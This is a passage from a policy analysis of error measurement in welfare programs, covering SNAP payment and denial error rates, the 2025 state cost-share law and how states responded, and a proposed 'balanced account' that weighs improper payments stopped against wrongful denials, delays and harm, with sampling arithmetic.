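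The distinction between claimants' and caseworkers' mistakes is legally sound, but it is a poor guide to hardship, because a claimant who misreads a form loses as much as one whose caseworker misreads it. It also gives the department less reason to improve the form. In a statement announcing the new figures in May 2026, a minister put the benefits of a new fraud and recovery law at £2.1 billion by 2030–31 (Parallel Parliament, 2026). That is less than claimants missed out on through their own mistakes in a single year.

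Neither British figure covers people whom the department refused outright. DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026) is based on a sample of payments, so rejected applicants cannot be selected.

### Two error rates for food assistance

SNAP samples payments and refusals separately and publishes an error rate for each in every state. For the payment error rate, states review about 50,000 cases a year and federal staff recheck about half, according to Fox 5 New York's *USDA* (2026). Reviewers ignore errors of $58 or less a month unless the household was ineligible. The 2025 rate was 10.62 percent, with 9.28 percent in overpayments and 1.33 percent in underpayments (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). The Department of Agriculture, which runs SNAP, values the errors at $10.1 billion (USDA, 2026).

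For the case and procedural error rate, reviewers check a sample of refusals and terminations to see whether the state had a correct reason and followed the rules. USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81 percent. This rate combines wrongful denials with procedural errors, such as sending an unclear letter to someone the state correctly refused because their income was too high. By itself, it therefore gives only an upper limit on the share of these decisions that were wrongful denials.

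The rates range from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia. New Mexico's rate was 54 percent, and the New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* sets a goal of 1 percent for the following year.

On average, states with lower payment error rates also had lower rates of faulty refusals. The opposite would be expected if states reduced payment errors mainly by refusing people. The averages below are calculated from the published state rates and count each state equally. The two sets of rates are a year apart.

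| Payment error rate, 2025 | States (including DC) | Average case and procedural error rate, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | 9 | 30% |
| 6% to under 13.33% | 35 | 41% |
| 13.33% or more | 7 | 55% |

States that pay accurately also tend to refuse accurately, probably because the same staff and software handle both. Utah is a clear exception. Its payment error rate was 5.5 percent, but reviewers found fault with 67 percent of its refusals. Massachusetts had a payment error rate of 12.5 percent but one of the lowest rates of faulty refusals, 21 percent.

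### Which error states must pay for

The 2025 budget law makes states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits, which the federal government had always covered in full. From October 2027, a state will owe nothing if its payment error rate is below 6 percent, 5 percent of benefits if the rate is between 6 and 8, 10 percent if it is between 8 and 10, and 15 percent above that. At 2025 error rates, Massachusetts would owe about $350 million a year and Utah nothing. The case and procedural error rate does not affect what a state owes. Congress ended performance bonuses in 2018, and the anti-hunger group FRAC (2026) says this left nothing to reward states for good access.

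Supporters have a reasonable argument for the charge, since states decide who gets SNAP and how much, and until now federal taxpayers bore most of the cost of the states' mistakes. AEI's *SNAP's new cost share requirement is a blunt but necessary tool* points out that states get a new chance each year to pay less by becoming more accurate.

Wrongful denials can affect the payment error rate, although critics often say they don't. The rate is the sum of the errors divided by the sum of the benefits, and *Paying for Payment Errors* (Corinth, 2026) shows that a refusal changes the total benefits the state pays. Adding a household lowers the rate if its expected error, as a share of its benefit, is smaller than the state's current rate.

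Suppose a state pays 100,000 households $300 each and has a 10 percent error rate, so errors come to $3 million out of $30 million. It then wrongly refuses 1,000 of them. If they are retired people with steady pensions, whom the state had always paid correctly, the error rate rises to 10.1 percent. If they are cleaners and day laborers whose benefits the state had gotten wrong by an average of 20 percent, the rate falls to 9.9 percent. The state's record therefore looks slightly worse when it turns away people with simple finances and slightly better when it turns away people whose income is hard to verify.

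Corinth also found that an underpayment raises the rate more than an overpayment of the same size. If a household is due $300 and gets $400, the error is 25 percent of what the state paid. If it gets $200, the error is 50 percent. An overpayment of up to $58 lowers the rate, because reviewers ignore the error but count the extra benefit in the total paid.

Once a state owes a share, every refusal also saves it money directly. At 15 percent, a household receiving $300 a month costs the state $540 a year. Corinth estimates Arizona's 15 percent share at $293 million, using 2025 benefits. *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift's Harm to Low-Income Families* (Bergh and Rosenbaum 2026) estimates about $200 million, using benefits from early fiscal 2026, when far fewer people were enrolled. Most of the difference comes from the smaller caseload, not from any improvement in accuracy.

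States with payment error rates of 13.33 percent or more in 2025 don't have to pay a share of SNAP benefit costs until at least October 2028, a delay that Congress reportedly added to win over Alaska's senators. New Jersey cut its rate from 14.33 to 6.86 percent and may now owe about $100 million for its first year, when it would have owed nothing had its rate stayed the same. Nebraska, at 5.9 percent, would owe about $20 million if its rate were a tenth of a point higher. Because the rates come from samples, Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, conclude that states' shares will vary considerably from year to year by chance alone.

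High stakes can also lead states to distort the data, because they do the first reviews themselves. The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), which campaigns for stricter welfare rules, cites a 2017 Justice Department finding that Alaska, Virginia and Wisconsin hid errors.

### How states have responded

The number of households on SNAP fell 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026, although unemployment rose slightly. By October 2026 more than 5 million people had left the program, according to CBPP's *States Are Rushing to Respond As Congress' SNAP Cost Shift Approaches* (2026). CBPP, the think tank where Bergh and Rosenbaum work, opposes the law. Some of the decline follows directly from the law, which extended work requirements and ended eligibility for some refugees and asylum seekers.

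Arizona, where the caseload fell by half, is the strongest case of a state restricting access. Bergh and Rosenbaum report that the state laid off hundreds of eligibility workers and then demanded more documents, and that it apparently refused applicants who couldn't prove who lived with them, even when nobody had reason to doubt what they said. Some applicants said officials had told them to find someone who would sign a statement that the applicant lived alone. Others had the papers but couldn't get through on the phone for the required interview. Arizona has since withdrawn the rule on proof of household members.

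Other states have added checks. Illinois and Georgia now make most households renew twice as often. CBPP counted roughly 100 bills in 35 states responding to the law's SNAP changes in 2026. At least seven states passed laws requiring more proof of citizenship, and four of them (Idaho, Iowa, Utah and Wyoming) already had payment error rates under 6 percent.

Extra checks may not reduce payment errors. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026) reported that Washington State's welfare department expected the new rules to cause more mistakes, and that an Ohio county official expected staff to review documents by hand. FRAC warns that demanding unnecessary proof creates backlogs, which lead states to pay benefits based on outdated information.

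Corinth tested whether the charge explains the fall in enrollment. States with 2024 error rates between 6 and 13.33 percent had the most to gain from lowering their rates in 2026, because a lower rate could reduce their bills for two years. Their caseloads fell by 10.3 percent on average, or 9.0 percent without Arizona. Caseloads fell by 7.0 percent in states with error rates already below 6 percent, and by 7.2 percent in states with rates above 13.33 percent, which could postpone payment by staying above that level. In a month-by-month comparison, Corinth found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

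This is good evidence against the claim that the states with most at stake cut the most. As Corinth acknowledges, it is weaker evidence that the charge had no effect, because the comparison can't detect a response that all states share. Georgia and Illinois suggest such a response. Both had 2025 rates above 13.33 percent, so more frequent checks could cost them money by bringing their rates down. Illinois would owe about $650 million in fiscal 2029 if its 2026 rate fell just below the threshold. Officials didn't have the final 2025 rates until June 2026 and may simply have wanted fewer errors.

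Four of the 39 states surveyed by APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies, reported that they might pause or leave SNAP. A state that left would have no payment errors, but none of its poor families would receive SNAP.

The case and procedural error rate could help show how many of the 2026 refusals were faulty. Arizona's rate was 29 percent in fiscal 2024, well below the national rate, so a sharp rise would stand out. But USDA published the 2024 rates nine months after the fiscal year ended. On the same schedule, the rates for fiscal 2026, the first full year under the new law, will appear around June 2027, more than a year after Arizona's caseload halved.

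## How to build a balanced account of errors

A balanced account of errors reports the improper payments a system stopped together with the valid claims it denied or delayed. SNAP publishes error rates for both payments and refusals, but in separate reports, and neither rate appears with a savings total.

### What goes on each line

| Line | What the agency records |
|---|---|
| Improper payments stopped | Value of flagged claims that an independent reviewer has confirmed as improper |
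| Money collected | Repayments received, less refunds |
| Valid claims denied | Number of people and the amount the agency owes them |
| Valid claims delayed | Number of people and days they waited for payment |
| Review and appeal costs | The agency's spending, and claimants' time and expenses |
| Improper payments missed | Estimated value of improper claims that nobody flagged |

The first line, confirmed savings, should include only claims with positive evidence that they were improper. A missing document is not enough. Rules from OMB (2021), the White House budget office, already require agencies to estimate "unknown" payments separately from improper ones. A balanced account should do the same, counting a claim with a missing payslip as neither a confirmed saving nor a wrongful denial until someone determines whether the claim was proper.

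Money that an agency withholds from a person entitled to it is a debt, not a saving. If the agency refuses a valid $1,000 claim, it owes $1,000 from the day the payment was due. When it pays, the account removes the debt and records the wait as a delay. *Optimizing Payment Integrity Activities* (2021), a guide by the CFO Council, a group of federal agencies' finance chiefs, treats underpayments similarly. It says agencies deciding whether to correct them shouldn't consider what else the money could buy, because the government has to pay it anyway. Wrongly denied claims stay in the account even if the denial becomes legally final when the appeal deadline passes, because the account measures errors and a missed deadline doesn't make a valid claim improper.

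A balanced account should list delay separately because savings totals leave it out. Gilman gives an extreme example from the Social Security Administration, which began using AI to check claims made by phone and found that two out of 110,000 had a high probability of being fraudulent. The checks came with a three-day wait, which the agency later dropped. If every claimant waited three days, the checks caused about 330,000 days of delay to find two suspicious claims.

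Total days waited can hide the longest waits, so the agency should also report how many people waited longer than a month, for example. A hundred people who wait three days and three people who wait a hundred days both add up to 300 days. A good model can shorten waits. The National Audit Office found private companies using risk scores to process low-risk transactions automatically, which is faster and cheaper.

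An account of claimants' costs can start with their time. The CFO Council gives the example of a control that takes each of 8 million recipients five extra minutes. At $7.25 an hour, the federal minimum wage, that time is worth about $4.8 million a year. The account can value hours spent on hold or preparing an appeal the same way.

The last line is there to prevent the opposite bias. An agency could avoid all wrongful denials by never refusing anyone, and the money lost would appear only as improper payments missed. Weidinger (2026), in *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, cites a 36 percent improper payment rate in Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a temporary federal program, and thinks this understates the losses.

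### Which files to check

An agency's ordinary records can show how much money it collected and what its own costs were. For most of the rest of the account, an independent reviewer has to re-examine random samples of the claims the system flagged, the claims it let through, and the cases people abandoned.

Abandoned cases are the easiest to forget. They include applicants who never answered a letter, people who withdrew after a request for more documents, and people who lost coverage because they missed a deadline. Nobody found these people ineligible, and few of them appeal.

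Abandoned cases are also the hardest to check, because some people can't be reached. Suppose reviewers sample 683 abandoned cases and settle 410 of them, of which 123 were valid. If all the unsettled cases were improper, 18 percent of the sample was valid. If they were all valid, the share was 58 percent. The 40-point gap is the share of cases left unsettled, so a bigger sample wouldn't narrow it. The agency would do better to spend the money on phone calls, home visits and wage records for the same 683 people. GAO urged OMB to tell agencies how to treat cases with no response when they test payments, and OMB did so in 2021. Samples of abandoned cases need an equally clear rule, since agencies often close these cases because the person didn't respond.

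As with the Universal Credit referrals, reviewers shouldn't know which files the system flagged. Ugale argues that audits should also cover how people use these tools. An agency could measure how far its staff defer to the risk scores by giving the same 200 files to two randomly chosen groups of reviewers and showing the scores to only one. If the group that sees the scores refuses 120 claims and the other refuses 90, the scores probably led to about 30 extra refusals.

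The agency can also use the settled files to retrain its model, since their labels don't depend on earlier flags.

### How many files to check

OMB considers a method for estimating improper payments statistically valid if it produces an estimate with a confidence interval. The same standard suits wrongful denials. For a simple random sample, the number of files is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

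Here p is the share the agency expects to find, e is the margin of error it will accept, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence.

If the agency expects 20 percent of its flags to be wrong and wants an estimate within 3 percentage points, it needs to review 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.03², or about 683 files. Estimating improper payments among the claims it let through takes a larger sample. If it expects 2 percent of those claims to be improper, a margin of 3 points would be useless, since the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 5 percent. A margin of half a point takes about 3,012 files, of which only about 60 would be improper.

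Halving the margin of error quadruples the required sample, so agencies should decide how precise an answer they need. Federal rules for child care subsidies, as CustomsMobile reprints them, require states to estimate improper payments within 5 percentage points at 90 percent confidence, which takes at most 271 files. Small samples can still rule out high error rates. If reviewers check 300 denials and find no mistakes, the agency can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of all denials were wrong.

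With 683 abandoned cases added, the three samples come to 4,378 files, which would cost about $438,000 to check at an assumed $100 each. An agency that pays out $1 billion a year would spend 0.04 percent of that to learn how much of its savings is real. The number of files hardly depends on the size of the program, so an agency that pays out $10 million a year would spend over 4 percent on the same checks. The smaller agency could accept a margin of error of 10 percentage points on its wrong-flag share, which takes 62 files, or combine several years of files.

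Comparisons between groups of claimants need larger samples. If a group makes up a tenth of the flags, a sample of 683 will contain about 68 of its cases, and the margin of error for that group will be over 9 points. The agency should sample more of that group's cases and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Gilman wants agencies to track accuracy by race, age, disability and other characteristics through the appeals process. A sample would be more reliable, since some groups may appeal less often.

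An agency can use a sample to estimate how much it owes, but not to identify everyone it owes. Reviewers can narrow the search by recording which rule produced each flag. If 90 percent of the sampled flags from one rule were wrong, the agency should reopen every case decided under that rule. Michigan could have caught its averaging of quarterly wages this way in the first few months of MiDAS.

### The account for Systems A and B

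In the earlier example, Systems A and B each screen 10,000 claims of $1,000. A tenth of wrongly denied people appeal, and four in five of them win. Suppose also that nobody else appeals, and that each appeal lasts 150 days, takes ten hours of the claimant's time and costs the agency $200.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Improper payments stopped | $400,000 | $450,000 |
| Money collected | $0 | $0 |
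| Valid claims denied | 200 | 1,550 |
| Still owed to those claimants | $184,000 | $1,426,000 |
| Valid claims paid 150 days late | 16 | 124 |
| Agency's appeal costs | $4,000 | $31,000 |
| Claimants' time on appeals | 200 hours | 1,550 hours |
| Improper payments missed | $100,000 | $50,000 |

Neither system collects anything because both stop claims before payment. With the money still owed on its own line, B's lead shrinks to $50,000.

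To get that $50,000, B wrongly denies 1,350 more people, 27 for every extra improper claim it stops. Before review and appeal costs, B is better only if the average wrongful denial does less than about $37 of harm ($50,000 divided by 1,350). B's extra appeals cost the agency $27,000, which lowers the limit to about $17. If handling each of B's 1,400 extra flags also costs more than about $16, A is better even if wrongful denials do no harm.

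An agency that estimates these figures from samples has to compare them carefully. For example, from a sample of 683 of B's 2,000 flags, it would estimate that B stopped 450 improper claims, with a margin of error of about 51. That margin is as large as B's advantage over A.

The agency can get a much better answer by running both systems on the same claims and checking only the ones where they disagree. Suppose B flags everything that A flags, plus 1,400 more. From a sample of 683 of those 1,400, the agency would estimate that B catches 50 more improper claims than A, give or take 14. The limit on harm would then be between about $26 and $48.

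The account also leaves out deterrence, which may be B's main strength. At the eight-to-one ratio that Shi found for Medicare's hospital audits, B's extra $50,000 would come with another $400,000 in deterred improper claims, and the limit on harm would rise to about $333. But strict checks can also deter people who qualify, as Indiana's probably did. An agency should add a line for deterrence only if a comparison group shows how many valid claims the checks deterred along with the improper ones.

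### Putting a figure on harm

This calculation counts the harm a wrongful denial does to someone beyond the money the agency owes and will repay. If the agency never repays the money, the claimant has lost at least $1,000, about 27 times the $37 limit. In the example, 1,426 of the people B wrongly denied are in that position. B can therefore be the better system only if the agency finds and pays them.

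A wrongful denial can easily cost someone more than $37, even with full repayment. Five hours of forms and phone calls, valued at the minimum wage, come to $36.25 before any late fees or loan interest. A survey of a random sample of wrongly denied people could record how long they spent, what they borrowed and which bills they missed.

Comparing wrongly denied people with similar people whom the agency paid on time would give stronger evidence. Some reviewers are stricter than others, so if an agency assigns claims to reviewers at random, two people with nearly identical claims can get different decisions by luck. Researchers could follow both groups through credit reports, eviction filings and hospital records. The difference between the groups would include harms that people don't mention in a survey or don't connect to the denial.

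Legal settlements are a weaker guide because they reflect what lawyers could prove and what a government agreed to pay. The smallest fixed payment in the Robodebt settlement was 1,000 Australian dollars, far above the limit for System B. But it went to people who had faced false debts, which may do more harm than a refused claim.

Some harms are hard to express in dollars. Few people would accept any dollar figure for a suicide after a false debt, and an agency that made one up would be hiding a moral judgment inside a calculation. Beside the dollar amounts, the account can instead report the number of such harms, including evictions, canceled operations, and deaths that a coroner linked to a debt notice.

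The break-even figure is useful because officials don't have to agree on the exact dollar value of the harm from a wrongful denial, only on whether it is more or less than $37. An agency comparing A and B could publish a short statement saying that B stops 50 more improper claims and wrongly denies 1,350 more people, so it is better only if the average wrongful denial does less than $37 of harm, or $17 after appeal costs. Anyone who prefers B would then have to defend the claim that the harm is that small.

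The answer can change when improper claims are common. Suppose 36 percent of the 10,000 claims were improper, as in Weidinger's pandemic example, and each system caught and wrongly flagged the same proportions as before. B would stop 360 more improper claims than A and wrongly deny about 910 more people, which raises the limit to about $396. If the agency repaid people quickly, B might be the better choice. Whether the true harm is $200 or $600 could affect the choice, so evidence about harm would be worth paying for.

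### Existing rules and proposals

OMB's rules are the closest thing to a system that could produce a balanced account of errors, because they already require federal programs with large improper payments to estimate them every year from statistically valid samples. OMB also says that these requirements shouldn't harm a program's mission. But an agency can comply without counting the valid claims it refuses, because none of OMB's ten compliance tests covers wrongful denials. One of the tests, repeated in a guide from CIGIE, the council of federal inspectors general, is that improper and unknown payments stay below 10 percent. Agencies could add denied and abandoned claims to the samples they already draw, but Congress or OMB would probably have to require it.

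The CFO Council's optional guide goes further by helping agencies decide what rate of improper payments to tolerate when preventing more of them would cost too much or damage the program. An agency first compares the overpayments a control would prevent with the cost of running it, the burden on claimants and the other uses of the money. It then scores, from −3 to +3, effects it can't express in dollars, such as access to benefits and speed of payment, and weights the scores by importance. If a control significantly impedes the program's mission, the agency shouldn't adopt it, even if it saves money.

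That last rule offers protection, but the scoring is too coarse to apply it well. The costs in the guide's example don't include the money eligible people lose when a control wrongly refuses them, so those losses have to appear as a low score for access. An official could reasonably give a −2 both to a control that wrongly refuses 155 people and to one that wrongly refuses 1,550. Entering the estimated number of wrongful denials and the amount owed to the people denied would fix this without changing the rest of the method.

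The National Audit Office's advice is mainly about returns, and it recommends that departments keep their fraud tools under review to maximise savings. Its diagram of this process includes false positives, but as correct cases that staff must spend time reviewing. This works if staff review every flag properly, because each mistake then costs the department money and it has a reason to make fewer. If the department refuses flagged claims without a review, a false positive costs it nothing and adds to its savings.

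Gilman's "support-first" model would replace what she calls the fraud-first presumption, under which systems treat people's mistakes as likely fraud. Officials would avoid the word "fraud" until a person had found that the claimant intended to deceive, and a person would decide every case of possible overpayment. Vendors and agencies would test their systems before using them. They would then publish how many people they accused and why, how many appealed, how many cases turned out to be honest mistakes, and the rates of false positives and false negatives.

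Of these proposals, Gilman's covers the most lines of the account. She argues that acceptable error rates are policy choices that the public should debate, which is a good reason to publish a break-even figure. Her proposal doesn't explain how to measure the rates, and the method matters. For example, she would make vendors pay a penalty for accusations that prove unfounded. If the penalty depended on successful appeals, a vendor would gain from notices that people didn't understand. Basing the penalty on a random sample of flags would remove that advantage.

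Gilman also discusses algorithmic impact assessments, which set out a tool's likely harms before an agency uses it. These are worth doing, but they are only predictions. Amsterdam tested its welfare model thoroughly in advance, yet bias reappeared in the opposite direction when the model was used on live applications. An agency would need a balanced account of errors to find out whether its assessment had been right.

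Algorithm registers list the tools that public bodies use so that outsiders can scrutinize them. The UK has made entries mandatory, but the National Audit Office found that public bodies had not complied for most of their fraud tools. By early 2026 the register had only 125 records, of which 11 mentioned fraud, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*. Even a complete register would mostly describe the tools, and descriptions can be out of date or wrong. Each entry could also include the latest account of the tool's errors, with the date of the sample.

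Officials told the National Audit Office that they sometimes struggle to be transparent without helping fraudsters get around their controls. That risk is a serious objection to publishing the rules and thresholds a model uses, or the miss rate for each type of claim. If fraudsters learned that an agency missed 30 percent of improper claims under $500 but only 2 percent of larger ones, they would file small claims.

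The objection that publishing error figures helps fraudsters is much weaker for yearly totals than for detailed breakdowns. Knowing that half of an agency's flags were wrong doesn't tell a fraudster how to avoid being flagged, and governments already publish estimates of the fraud and error they fail to stop. An agency could publish its totals and give the detailed breakdown to its auditors in confidence.
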